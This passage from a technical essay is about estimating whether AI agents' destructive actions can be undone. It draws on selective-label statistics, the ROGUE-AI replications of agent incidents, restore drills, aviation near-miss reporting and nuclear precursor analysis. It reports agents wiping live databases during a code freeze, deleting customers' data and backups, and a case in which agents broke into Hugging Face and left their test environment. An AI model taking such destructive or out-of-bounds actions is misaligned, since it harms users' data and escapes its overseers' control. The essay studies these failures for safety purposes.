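If the log has no field for the state of the backup, the estimator assigns a 2% risk to every deletion. A company that replaced the engineer with this estimator and blocked only actions above 5% would allow all 1,000 deletions and permanently lose 89 databases, compared with the engineer's 16. Testing the estimator on the log beforehand would not reveal the problem, because 2% of the logged deletions were irreversible. The core difficulty, as D'Amour (2025) describes it in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the evaluation data come from the decision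 system that people want to improve.

For irreversibility, the selection happens twice, because we learn whether data can be restored only if somebody allows the deletion and somebody then tries to restore the data. If $A=1$ means that somebody tried, an estimator fitted to known recoveries and failures estimates $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1, A=1)$.

### Weighting the outcomes that remain

The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting, which the previous section applied to uneven reporting. Each case with a known outcome gets the weight

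$$w_i = \frac{1}{P(D=1 \mid x_i)}$$

so that it also stands for similar cases that the engineer blocked. In the example, the engineer allowed 800 of 900 deletions with a working backup, so each of these counts as 1.125. The engineer allowed 10 of 100 with a broken backup, so each of those counts as 10. The 16 recorded losses then become $8 \times 1.125 + 8 \times 10 = 89$, which is the correct number.

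This works only if the log includes everything that both influenced the engineer and predicts the outcome. If it has no field for the backup, all the allowed deletions get the same weight of about 1.23, and the estimate stays at 2%. An engineer may also have heard over lunch that last night's backup failed, which logs don't record. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

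The weighting also requires that every kind of action has some chance of going ahead. If a new company rule forbids all deletions without a working backup, $P(D=1 \mid x)$ is zero for those deletions, so the weight would be $1/0$ and the log has no outcomes to apply it to. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this is normal under selective labels, because the cases that experts find easiest to refuse never appear among the labelled ones. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model's predictions about such a group are extrapolated from other people.

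*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also relies on both conditions to get single estimates. When the decision-maker has information that is not in the data, the paper gives only partial results, for specific loss functions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose to fill the gap with the experts' judgment. If the probability that experts allow a case is below a small $\varepsilon$, the researcher accepts their prediction as the label and weights the remaining cases as usual. They tested this with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which calls to investigate, and the data show whether a child was in care outside the home within two years only for the calls they investigated. The method did not change overall performance, probably because there were few calls that staff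 were almost certain to dismiss. It did help in a second test with partly artificial labels, but the researchers had constructed those labels so that confident dismissals were always correct. The second test therefore does not show whether that assumption holds in practice.

The assumption is questionable for deletions. Engineers may consistently refuse to delete a live database because that would interrupt the service, even if they could restore it within an hour. An estimator that treated their refusals as evidence of irreversibility would again be learning which actions are harmful instead of which are irreversible.

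Lakkaraju and colleagues use a different method, called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose a rota assigns requests to engineers so that each gets a similar mix, and one engineer allows 95% of them and another 80%. A researcher takes the requests that the lenient engineer allowed and removes those that the estimator rates as riskiest, until 80% of that engineer's original requests remain. If these led to fewer irreversible losses than the requests the strict engineer allowed, the estimator chose better. The comparison needs no guesses about missing outcomes, because the estimator only removes cases whose outcome is known. It works even if the engineers rely on information that the log lacks, but it can't evaluate an estimator on requests that even the lenient engineer refuses.

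### When the estimator decides what the log contains

Both methods need some variety in the decisions, and an automatic safeguard may remove it. A program with a fixed threshold either always allows a given action or always blocks it, so the probability of allowing it is 1 or 0, and weighting cannot help with the actions it blocks. Accepting consistent refusals as labels doesn't help either. Ten engineers who independently refuse a request provide some evidence about it, but when one program refuses it ten times, the last nine refusals add no evidence because the same rule produced them all.

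Suppose an estimator predicts that 30% of scratch database deletions are irreversible, because its training records came from a company that never backed those databases up. At the company that now uses it, the true figure is 0.1%. The estimator blocks all these deletions, so the log gains no new outcomes for them, and retraining on the old and new records together still gives 30%. When the estimator underestimates a risk instead, the action goes ahead and the losses enter the log, so retraining corrects the estimate, but only after the company has lost data.

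Retraining only on recent records can be worse. If the first estimator correctly blocks every deletion without a working backup, the new log contains only deletions with one, and about 1% of those are irreversible. A model fitted to this log has no examples of deletions without a working backup, so it may predict a 1% chance of irreversibility for them too, and allow them.

An online advertising company can avoid this by randomly allowing a few of the choices its model would reject. Doing the same with deletions would be the destructive experimenting that learning from records was meant to avoid. If a company let through five of the 100 deletions that had no working backup, it would expect four permanent losses. Trying a blocked or different action on a copy is a safer way to find out what it would have done.

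### ROGUE-AI: an incident with and without its blamed cause

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built such copies for reported failures of AI agents. Their framework, ROGUE-AI, treats an incident report as a causal claim: an agent with task $T$, in an environment $E$ that contains a hazard $H$, takes an action $a^*$ that causes the harm $h$. For a given model $M$, the effect of the hazard is

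$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)]$$

The notation $do(H)$ means that the experimenter introduces the hazard, whereas in an incident record the hazard may be present for reasons that also affect the outcome. If $\tau_M$ is positive, the report's explanation is correct for that model.

In the rebuilt Replit case, an agent must fix a bug in a demonstration app during a code freeze. The hazard is a set of tests that uses the live database, and an agent that runs them to check its work wipes 1,206 records. The matched control differs only in that the tests use a temporary database. The models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions. One of them, GPT-5.6-luna, wiped none in 60 further sessions with the hazard, so the size of the effect also depends on the model.

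A replication has to meet five conditions. A deliberately reckless program must be able to cause the harm when the hazard is present, no program must be able to cause it in the control, and the two versions must differ only in the hazard. If these three hold, the difference in harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in that replication. The other two conditions concern how closely the replication resembles the original event. An ordinary way of doing the task must lead to the hazard, and the builder must not add rules, pressure or hints that are missing from the report.

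AI agents from several companies did most of the collecting and building. They found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and compared each with the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 of the records, usually a number, a date or a model's name. Two others conflicted with their sources. One was a headline about an AI agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the deletion to human error. Wang, Alam and colleagues judged 199 incidents suitable, and the agents built 108 replications of 96 of them, at an average cost of $3.28 including the tests.

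Five current models then ran each version three times. They caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control sessions. Combining the models gave these results:

| Result | Replications |
|---|---|
| Significantly more harm with the hazard than without it | 32 |
| Some harm with the hazard, but not a significant difference | 23 |
| Some harm, but no control to compare it with | 2 |
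| No harm in any session with the hazard | 51 |

In the main runs, the five current models reproduced the reported harm in only 57 of the 108 cases (53%). Wang, Alam and colleagues looked into the other 51. Older or weaker models caused the harm in 23 of them without any changes to the setup, which suggests that current models no longer make those mistakes. The harm occurred in another 16 after the builders gave the agent more turns or restored details of the original product. The paper's headline figure of 89% reproduced includes these 39 cases.

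Twelve replications never reproduced the harm, and seven of these involved destructive actions or cloud operations, the categories most relevant to irreversibility. Their reports describe the harmful command but little of what led up to it, so the builders had to guess the earlier conversation. A failed replication is weak evidence that a report is wrong. Even if 15 sessions all pass without harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 20%.

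Checks on the builders' work gave mixed results. A second model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions. The new versions led to harm in 11 of 30 sessions and the existing ones in 11 of 33, with no harm in either set of controls. But the two versions gave the same result on whether the incident repeats for only 6 of the 11, so ROGUE-AI's overall rates are probably more reliable than its results for single incidents. The automatic reviews rejected all eight builds that another AI agent had judged faulty, but also 11 of the 18 that the agent had judged sound. Seven of the successful replications have no control that differs from the incident version only in the hazard, so something else may explain part of the effect.

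### Harm is still not irreversibility

Of the 199 suitable incidents, 72 caused harm in the wild, meaning outside tests and demonstrations. Data loss was the most common harm (32 cases), and 62 of the 72 incidents had no attacker. Usually the agent acted on the wrong target (23 cases) or took a drastic step without the confirmation or limits people would normally require (21 cases). An irreversibility estimator should therefore concentrate on ordinary work. The 32 data losses can't all be counted as positive examples, because the incidents' labels don't include whether anyone restored the data, and the collection includes the Replit and DataTalks.Club deletions, which both ended in recovery.

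The replications have the same limitation. When a session ends, a program counts it as harmful if files, rows or branches are gone. ROGUE-AI therefore tests what caused the harm, not whether anyone could have undone it. It also changes the environment and lets the agent choose, so it doesn't directly compare two actions in the same situation.

Wang, Alam and colleagues came closer to that comparison. They stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, with one thing changed each time. In 118 of the sessions, at least one change removed the harm, most often a change to the request or a warning about the hazard. This explains why the agents chose the action, but it doesn't show what another action would have led to.

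The researchers added a note after each tool output in replications that a model had repeated often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions when the note named both the hazard and its consequence, and in 58% when the note gave only the fact. The other four models improved less and still caused harm in up to 62% of sessions. If an estimator warns an agent that a database has no backup, the warning should probably add that nobody will be able to restore it.

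### What a replication of irreversibility would need

To test irreversibility, the experimenter has to set the action and the means of recovery, and then measure restoration:

$$\theta(a,m) = \Pr[\text{earlier state restored by the deadline} \mid do(a),\, do(m)]$$

Here $m$ stands for the backups, tools and permissions that the stated parties have. Changing $a$ while keeping $m$ the same shows how another action would have ended. Changing $m$ while keeping $a$ the same shows how much a particular backup is worth. An experiment would take five steps:

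1. Copy the system as it was just before the action, with every backup in its actual condition. A copy of GitLab's system would have to include the empty storage bucket.
2. Give whoever attempts the restoration only the permissions that the stated parties had.
3. Run the recorded action on the copy, so that it can destroy backups too.
4. Have several people or programs attempt the restoration by different methods until the deadline.
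5. Compare the result with the earlier state, and record the time taken and anything still missing.

Several attempts are necessary because reversibility depends on the best possible way of acting. If ten independent attempts fail, the success rate of such attempts could still be as high as 26%. Ten attempts with the same wrong method provide little more evidence than one.

The comparison in the last step needs a tolerance. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) measured how well an AI agent returns to its earlier behaviour after someone undoes a change to it. Running the same unchanged agent twice gave a fidelity of only 0.95, because both the agent and the simulated user behave partly at random. A restored agent that scores 0.95 may therefore be fully restored. The paper also notes that writing back the old version cannot recall answers users have already received. A test on an isolated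 copy would miss this effect because it has no real users.

Copies held by outsiders are harder to include in a reconstruction. An offline reconstruction of Grigorev's account would lack the snapshot that only AWS staff could see, so it would wrongly label his deletion irreversible even with AWS's help. ROGUE-AI had a similar problem with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It could test how the agents began to coordinate, but not how they left their test environment, because that depended on OpenAI's own infrastructure. A replication could include the host's means of recovery only if the host took part.

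Some of the necessary tools exist. *AgentRewind* (2026) lists programs that save and restore the state of files and running processes. A researcher could use them to start many trials from the same situation. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers study rollback as a mechanism and almost never measure how well it works.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery using paired runs, though from a different kind of fault. An agent carries out a task twice with the same random seed. In one run, a service performs the requested action but its confirmation never arrives, so the agent doesn't know whether to try again. Two small language models completed 2,406 of 2,880 tasks without the fault, and recovered from the fault in 1,124 of those 2,406 (47%). Counting only the tasks that the agent can complete without the fault separates poor recovery from poor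 skill, and a restoration experiment should do the same.

The recovery rate depended heavily on the service. On three tasks where the service could recognise a repeated request by its key, agents that sent keys always recovered. On five others, where nothing prevented duplicates, agents that retried duplicated the action every time. These results support treating the means of recovery as an input to the estimator. They provide no evidence about restoring deleted data, because nothing in these trials depended on a backup.

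### Restore drills as a source of labels

Many companies already test restorations without waiting for an accident, as Grigorev's nightly test does on a small scale. Facebook has described a system that continuously restores database backups onto separate machines. Each job selects a backup, downloads it, loads it, checks the data and, if necessary, replays later changes. A job that fails stops in a state named after the step that failed, so every job produces a label, and each failure gives some indication of its cause. At GitLab, such a job would have failed no later than the download step, because the backup bucket was empty. Facebook reports that restore tests can catch bugs in the database software and flaws in the backup process, but its description includes no failure rates.

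AWS offers its customers a similar service, which runs scheduled restore tests from specified or randomly chosen backups and records how long each takes. The customer can add a check of the restored data, and AWS stores the result separately from the job's completion status. The result of this check should be the label, because a restore job can complete and still produce unusable data. The customer also chooses the role under which the test runs. That role should have the permissions that staff would have in an emergency, because an administrator may be able to restore data that an ordinary engineer could not.

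Recovery tests have to record more detail than pass or fail. *11.5: Test Data Recovery*, part of a specification for assessing security controls, counts how many restored backups work and how many don't. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends judging a test by the integrity of the data, the time taken, and how much recent data is missing. By these criteria, GitLab's 2017 recovery produced usable data but was slow and lost the most recent changes.

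Few recovery test results are published. Veeam's *Most Organizations are Failing Their BC/DR Tests in 2024* reports a survey in which only 58% of servers resumed within the expected time during the organisations' last large recovery test. The figure is self-reported, and Veeam has a reason to publicise it because it sells backup software. A server that misses its deadline may also resume an hour later, so in the cure model the other 42% are cases still open at the deadline, not irreversible losses.

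Large drills also leave recoveries untried. IBM notes that if a first disaster-recovery test fails, a second or third is usually too expensive. Staff promise to fix the fault they found, but another they missed might also have made the test fail. IBM suggests restoring a random file from every computer each day and the most important systems in full every week. Such frequent, small tests would give an estimator far more labels than a yearly exercise, and a failed test is easy to repeat after a repair.

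Ordinary drills leave out the accident itself. They start from a backup that still exists, while the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club removed the customers' backups along with the data. If a backup is the only means of recovery, then

$$\Pr(\text{restored} \mid a) = \Pr(\text{backup survives } a) \times \Pr(\text{restoration works} \mid \text{backup survives})$$

and a drill measures only the second factor. Suppose 98% of drills succeed, but one deletion in four also removes the backups. The chance of restoration is then about 74%, and an estimator fitted to the drills alone would put the risk of a permanent loss at 2% when it is 26%. To measure both factors, a company would run the destructive command on a disposable copy first and then start the drill.

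Drills avoid the zero probabilities that make weighting fail, as long as the company tests every kind of system sometimes. The company also knows the weights exactly, because it decides how often to test each system. Suppose it has 1,000 live databases and 9,000 archives, and each month it tests a random tenth of the live databases and a random hundredth of the archives. One of the 100 live database tests fails, as do nine of the 90 archive tests. The raw failure rate is 5.3%, but each live database test represents ten databases and each archive test represents a hundred archives, so the weighted rate is 9.1%.

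## Near-miss reporting in aviation

Restore drills produce recoveries deliberately, but recoveries also happen in ordinary work whenever somebody catches a mistake in time. Civil aviation has collected such cases for fifty years. People write down what nearly went wrong, and equipment separately records every flight, including uneventful ones.

### How a report becomes an alert

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. According to AOPA, the US association of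 aircraft owners and pilots, United Airlines had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its crews found such clearances confusing, but the FAA did not know what to do with the information.

The FAA opened its own reporting programme in 1975 and had received nothing after six months. The pilots' union argued that the FAA could not be the recipient, and proposed NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what now happens to a report:

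1. Somebody involved in the event submits an account online or by post. Some accounts arrive through airlines' own reporting programmes.
2. Two analysts, with careers as pilots, controllers or mechanics behind them, read it within five working days. If they see a hazard that still exists, they send an alert without names to an organisation that can remove it.
3. The analysts combine all reports of one event into a single record. They matched 28% of reports in 2016, according to NASA (2017).
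4. They select some reports for full analysis and code them with a fixed set of terms. Only these reach the public database.
5. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up anything uncertain.
6. NASA returns the part of the form that bears the reporter's name, as proof of submission, then removes all identifying details from the record and destroys the original.

NASA usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53% of them, general aviation pilots 16% and flight attendants 15%. NASA issued 36 alerts that month. It cannot order anyone to act on its alerts, but people often act on them anyway. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

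The FAA grants limited immunity to pilots who file a report. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the breach was inadvertent, the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years, and the pilot filed the report within ten days. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed. Crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence do not qualify.

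ASRS excludes accidents, which limits what an irreversibility estimator can learn from it. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) illustrates the distinction with a cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out and an accident if it burns them in the process. ASRS offers an incentive only for reporting incidents, and the losses are mostly recorded in accident investigators' files. ASRS therefore contains many recoveries but few irreversible losses, which are the estimator's positive examples. A database built on news reports would probably have the opposite imbalance.

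### Reports without a denominator

NASA warned that the reports in its data are not a random sample. For example, it received several thousand reports a year of altitude deviations, where a crew strays from its assigned height, but these might have been more than half of all such deviations or only a small fraction. People also differ in how much they know about the reporting system and how willing they are to use it, and NASA could not fully measure the resulting biases.

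Trends in report counts are no more reliable as a guide to safety than the counts themselves. Report intake fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but the pandemic had also grounded much of the traffic, so the fall does not show whether an average flight became safer. In a review of its own voluntary programme, the Air Charter Safety Foundation considers the data good enough to direct attention to where risk is concentrated, but not to quantify how much the risk has changed (ACSF, 2026).

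Surveying pilots instead of waiting for them to report would in principle supply the missing rates. NASA ran a trial survey, but the National Academies found deficiencies serious enough to recommend against using its public data for rates or trends.

In automatic flight-data monitoring, an airliner's recorder stores measurements throughout every flight, and the airline's software searches them for events such as collision warnings. A US programme that pools data for the FAA and the industry has digital records from more than 32 million flights. Because the data include uneventful flights, an analyst can calculate the number of warnings per flight, whereas ASRS lacks this exposure denominator.

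An agent's operational log resembles a flight recorder because it contains routine deletions as well as disastrous ones. An incident database resembles ASRS, although most of its entries come from journalists rather than the people involved. Suppose a company's staff report 10 mistaken deletions one year and 30 the next, while the log shows that total deletions rose from 10,000 to 60,000. The rate of reported mistakes per deletion has halved. However, the log will rarely show why an engineer approved the wrong command. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* claims that an advantage of confidential reports is that someone can ask the reporter why a mistake happened.

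### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents independently of the FAA, then collected every record it could find of earlier close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters there. These counts come from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026):

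| Source | Period | Cases near the airport | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS public database | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Pilots' reports through their airlines | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Radar, within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 | 67 |
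| Radar, within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | 4,681 |

Airline pilots reported at most about a quarter of encounters within 500 feet, assuming that every report they filed concerned such an encounter. The ASRS figure is even lower, partly because the public database contains only reports that analysts selected.

The largest count is 15,214 encounters among 944,179 commercial flights in and out of the airport, or 1.6% of flights. These were not necessarily all near misses, because controllers at this airport often let pilots keep apart by sight, and radar does not show when they were doing so. Counting only encounters within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically reduces the total to 85, or about one flight in 11,000. (The NTSB's table gives 0.004% for these, but 85 out of 944,179 is 0.009%.) The FAA had no standard definition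 of "too close", and the count varies by a factor of nearly 180 depending on the threshold.

Early public discussion also confused voluntary reports with radar records. In March 2025, FlightGlobal quoted the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that the count of 15,214 events came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time. According to the final report, the count came from radar. Her criticism of the FAA still holds, but voluntary reports alone would have shown at most a few dozen events a year.

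One well-measured rate made the airport look safe but left out the landing aircraft most exposed to helicopters. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that first announces nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, orders the pilot to climb or descend. Near Washington there were 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. The rate excluded those landing aircraft because the system suppresses the orders below 900 feet during descent to avoid nuisance alarms. The milder traffic announcements continue lower down, but about half of the airliners using the airport were not set up to record them for monitoring.

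A company could make the same mistake with agents. If its log misses deletions made directly through a cloud host's interface, its rate of destructive actions per thousand calls will look very low because the worst calls aren't counted.

### Who had the data, and why the route stayed

Parts of the FAA had access to the radar data, but nobody routinely counted the encounters. One FAA program automatically flagged risky encounters and produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed these reports mainly for compliance with the rules and classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period.

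PSA Airlines saw its own collision warnings and received summaries from the shared programme three to six months late. It could not see the radar counts. The Army took no part in the shared programme and had no flight-data monitoring for its helicopters. Defense Department policy required such monitoring, but an Army official testified that nobody had funded it. As a result, the Army did not know how often its crews flew too high. On the stretch of the route where the collision happened, 260 of 523 helicopter flights over 13 months exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

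Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft kept triggering collision-avoidance warnings in airliners, because a pilot without the system receives no warning. When one operator learned of its involvement, it changed its procedures. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA notify everyone involved in such an event while the data still exist, and publish a database of objectively defined close encounters.

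More sharing would probably have helped, but some people had recognised the danger without these statistics. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, controllers formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the section of helicopter route beside the airport. Members recalled getting little explanation of why this was not done. They also proposed marking "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, saying that hotspots concern movement on the ground. The published route left about 75 feet between a helicopter at the route's maximum height over the eastern shore and an aeroplane on a normal descent to runway 33, which the jet was approaching.

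The NTSB's finding of probable cause includes the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review routes and available data regularly, and its failure to act on recommendations. In a presentation to the Board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) adds that staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety issues. A better estimate cannot remedy any of this unless it triggers something, such as a block on the action, or reaches a person who is obliged to respond.

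### What a model learns from the narratives

Researchers have trained models on ASRS reports for years. In *Ensemble Machine Learning Models for Aviation Incident Risk Prediction* (2019), Zhang and Mahadevan sorted events into five risk classes, from low to high, by their recorded consequences. They trained a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) to predict the class from the text of the analysts' summaries, and a group of neural networks to predict it from coded circumstances. They then combined the two predictions with a fusion rule.

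Researchers assign this kind of risk class by ranking consequences that analysts coded from people's written reports. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports. High accuracy would show that the model reproduces these judgments, but not that 80% of the events in some class were about to become fatal, because the data contain almost no fatal outcomes to check against.

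The reports from Washington show how misleading a label based on consequences can be. In April 2024 a captain reported a collision alert on the approach to the airport, caused by something about 300 feet below. The captain never saw it but took it to be a helicopter. Air traffic control had given no warning. The crew adjusted its descent and landed without further trouble, so such a label would probably be mild. Nine months later the collision happened near the same airport. Similarly, an estimator fitted only to outcomes would count all 15,214 radar encounters as safe flying. Estimating the probability of a collision from them would require a model of what else had to go wrong.

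Automatic analysis can still find patterns in such reports. After the accident, the FAA used an artificial intelligence model to categorise reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport. The resulting summary included missed traffic warnings, complicated airspace and evasive manoeuvres on approaches to runway 33, and the investigation later confirmed much of it. But by then the FAA already knew which reports to look at. Close calls with helicopters made up only 85 of the 16,116 reports that airline pilots had filed about this airport (0.5%) and 90 of 172,518 mandatory reports by controllers (0.05%). The NTSB's account does not show whether the model would have picked them out in 2024, when nobody was asking about helicopters.

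The confidentiality that makes people report also makes better labels hard to get. The public records omit details such as the exact time and the aircraft's registration, and NASA has destroyed the originals, so a researcher cannot match a report to a radar track to see how close the aircraft came. A reporting scheme for AI agents could avoid this by having whoever receives the confidential reports match each one to the agent's log before removing the names. During the telephone call, an analyst could also ask what stopped the loss, how much time remained, and who could have restored the data if nobody had noticed.

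### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

Aviation has a shared vocabulary for incidents. McGregor, who modeled the AI Incident Database on aviation's database and one other, points out that aviation accidents share a well-defined operational context, whereas people can apply AI to anything. A scheme limited to destructive actions on databases and files would have a much narrower context than AI in general, with a small set of fields for commands, permissions and backups. It would still need an agreed threshold for what counts as too close, which the Washington case shows aviation had not settled.

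Aviation equipment also changes more slowly than agents do. The rule that suppressed the collision orders near the ground reflects the technology available when engineers developed the system. Agents change within months, and some of the failures that ROGUE-AI replicated occurred only with older or weaker models. Near-miss reports will therefore become outdated fastest as evidence of which mistakes agents make. They should stay useful longer as evidence of whether a given deletion is recoverable, because that depends more on backups and permissions than on which model issued the command.

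Protecting reporters is harder with agents. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it away. A company whose agent nearly destroyed customer data fears lawsuits and lost business, and no single regulator can protect it from both. Its engineers fear their own managers, as some controllers did in Washington. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, ASRS also does not process reports with information about criminal offences and forwards them instead. Under a similar rule, an engineer whose agent has got into another company's system may not know whether that counts as a crime, and would have good reason not to report it.

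A company can count its own agents' calls, much as radar counts air traffic, and Anthropic has shown that a provider can sample nearly a million calls across its customers. Outsiders have no equivalent count, so a public database of agents' near misses would depend on providers to publish the total number of calls needed to calculate a near-miss rate.

The comparison with aviation is weakest on independent investigation. The public accounts of the PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club deletions come from customers, hosts and journalists, not from an investigator with the NTSB's powers. Even the NTSB got only limited, aggregated access to the airlines' proprietary data, under a memorandum that requires approval for each request. An investigator of AI incidents who depended on vendors' consent would probably see less.

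### Reporting near misses by AI agents

Other fields have copied ASRS. NASA runs a version for US railways and lists healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity among the professions that have built their own. Cybersecurity is the closest of these to work on software agents, and NASA (2021) presented the model to an audience from that field. A version for agents could follow the same design, in which a neutral receiver takes confidential reports from engineers, experts look for hazards that others share, and the host or vendor gets an alert.

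The PocketOS case suggests how sharing incident reports could help. Another Railway customer had already lost a volume to the same API call that later deleted PocketOS's database. As with the two flights into Dulles, the earlier incident was described where few others would look, in this case a support forum thread. Railway could have alerted every customer with little effort.

The NTSB's recommendations suggest a scheme based on logs. The scheme would define a near miss as any destructive call on live data that a safeguard stopped or that somebody undid within a fixed time, and would publish the number of near misses alongside the number of calls. Hosts would also tell customers when their data survived only because the host had a private copy. Otherwise, customers may believe that their own backups work, much as the helicopter operators did not know about the warnings they had caused.

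The main objection to voluntary reports is that people can report only what they notice. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that many consequential AI failures look like ordinary work, so users overlook them and come to accept them as normal. A pilot hears a collision alarm, but no alarm sounds when an agent deletes the wrong archive and a routine job happens to recreate it. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that systems keep an auditable record of every action, including the evidence used and the rule that authorised it. Such a record would reveal some unreported events, though someone would still have to decide which were dangerous.

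That decision takes expert time. ASRS analysts received about 408 reports per working day in 2023. If a log-based scheme flagged 0.8% of calls, the share that Claude judged irreversible in Anthropic's sample, a company making a million calls a day would generate 8,000 cases daily, most of them actions the user wanted, such as sending an email. The company would have to filter these automatically, but a filter can select the right events without anyone recognising the danger, as the FAA's 874 flagged encounters show.

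Publishing near misses could also show attackers which commands destroy the most. Sending the first alert only to the vendor reduces that risk but leaves other customers uninformed until the vendor acts. NASA relies on the recipients of its alerts to cooperate, but a scheme for agents could require a written reply by a fixed date and a warning to all customers if the hazard remains.

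## Estimating irreversible loss from near misses

A near-miss report can alert people to a hazard, but estimating irreversible loss also requires the probability that the event would have ended in a permanent loss. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started a programme to calculate such probabilities for reactors after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. That accident began when a relief valve stuck open. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio without damaging the reactor's core.

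The NRC treats such events as precursors, or near misses analysed as partly completed paths to a specified accident, in this case core damage. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a review committee recommended precursor analysis in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. The programme later estimated a one in 1,000 probability that the Davis-Besse valve failure would lead to core damage.

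### From an event to a probability

The analysis uses an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system may work or fail. Each path through the tree ends with the core either safe or damaged. The NRC has a model of this kind for each plant, and an analyst adapts it to the event:

1. Set the probability of the disturbance that occurred, such as a loss of power from the grid, to 1 and that of every other disturbance to 0.
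2. Set each component that failed or was out of service to "failed".
3. Leave each component that worked at its normal probability of failure, because it might not have worked.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each path, and add up the paths that end in core damage.

The total is the conditional core damage probability (CCDP):

$$\text{CCDP} = \sum_{k \in D}\ \prod_{j} P\big(b_{kj} \mid b_{k1},\dots,b_{k,j-1},\,F\big)$$

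Here $D$ is the set of paths that end in core damage, $b_{kj}$ is the $j$-th branch on path $k$, and $F$ is the disturbance and the failures that occurred. Each probability depends on the earlier branches because, for example, a pump may be more likely to fail once the power is off.

Sometimes equipment is broken for a while but no disturbance occurs. The analyst then calculates the increase in the probability of core damage over that period, which is roughly

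$$\Delta\text{CDP} \approx (\lambda_F - \lambda_0)\,T$$

where $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_0$ are the yearly rates of core damage with and without the fault, and $T$ is the time it lasted, up to one year. At the North Anna plant in 2020, a diesel generator was unavailable for 73 days, and for 40 hours of that time another one was too. The increase was 3×10⁻⁶. By the same logic, GitLab's empty backup bucket was a precursor before anyone deleted anything.

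An event counts as a precursor if its CCDP or ΔCDP is at least 10⁻⁶, although some plants have a higher threshold for disturbances, to exclude routine shutdowns. The NRC calls precursors of at least 10⁻⁴ "important" and those of at least 10⁻³ "significant". Its list of significant precursors has a highest value of 0.4, for a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975. The most recent entry, at 6×10⁻³, is a set of faults at Davis-Besse in 2002. Three Mile Island isn't on the list because its core was damaged.

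### The storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020, a storm with winds that probably peaked near 130 miles per hour damaged all six outside power sources of the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. Its two emergency diesel generators ran until staff restored outside power about 25 hours later. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, and operators opened a bypass. The core was unharmed, but *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (Hunter, 2021) estimates the conditional core damage probability (CCDP) at 8×10⁻⁴, or one in 1,250, with a 90% interval from 1×10⁻⁴ to 2×10⁻³.

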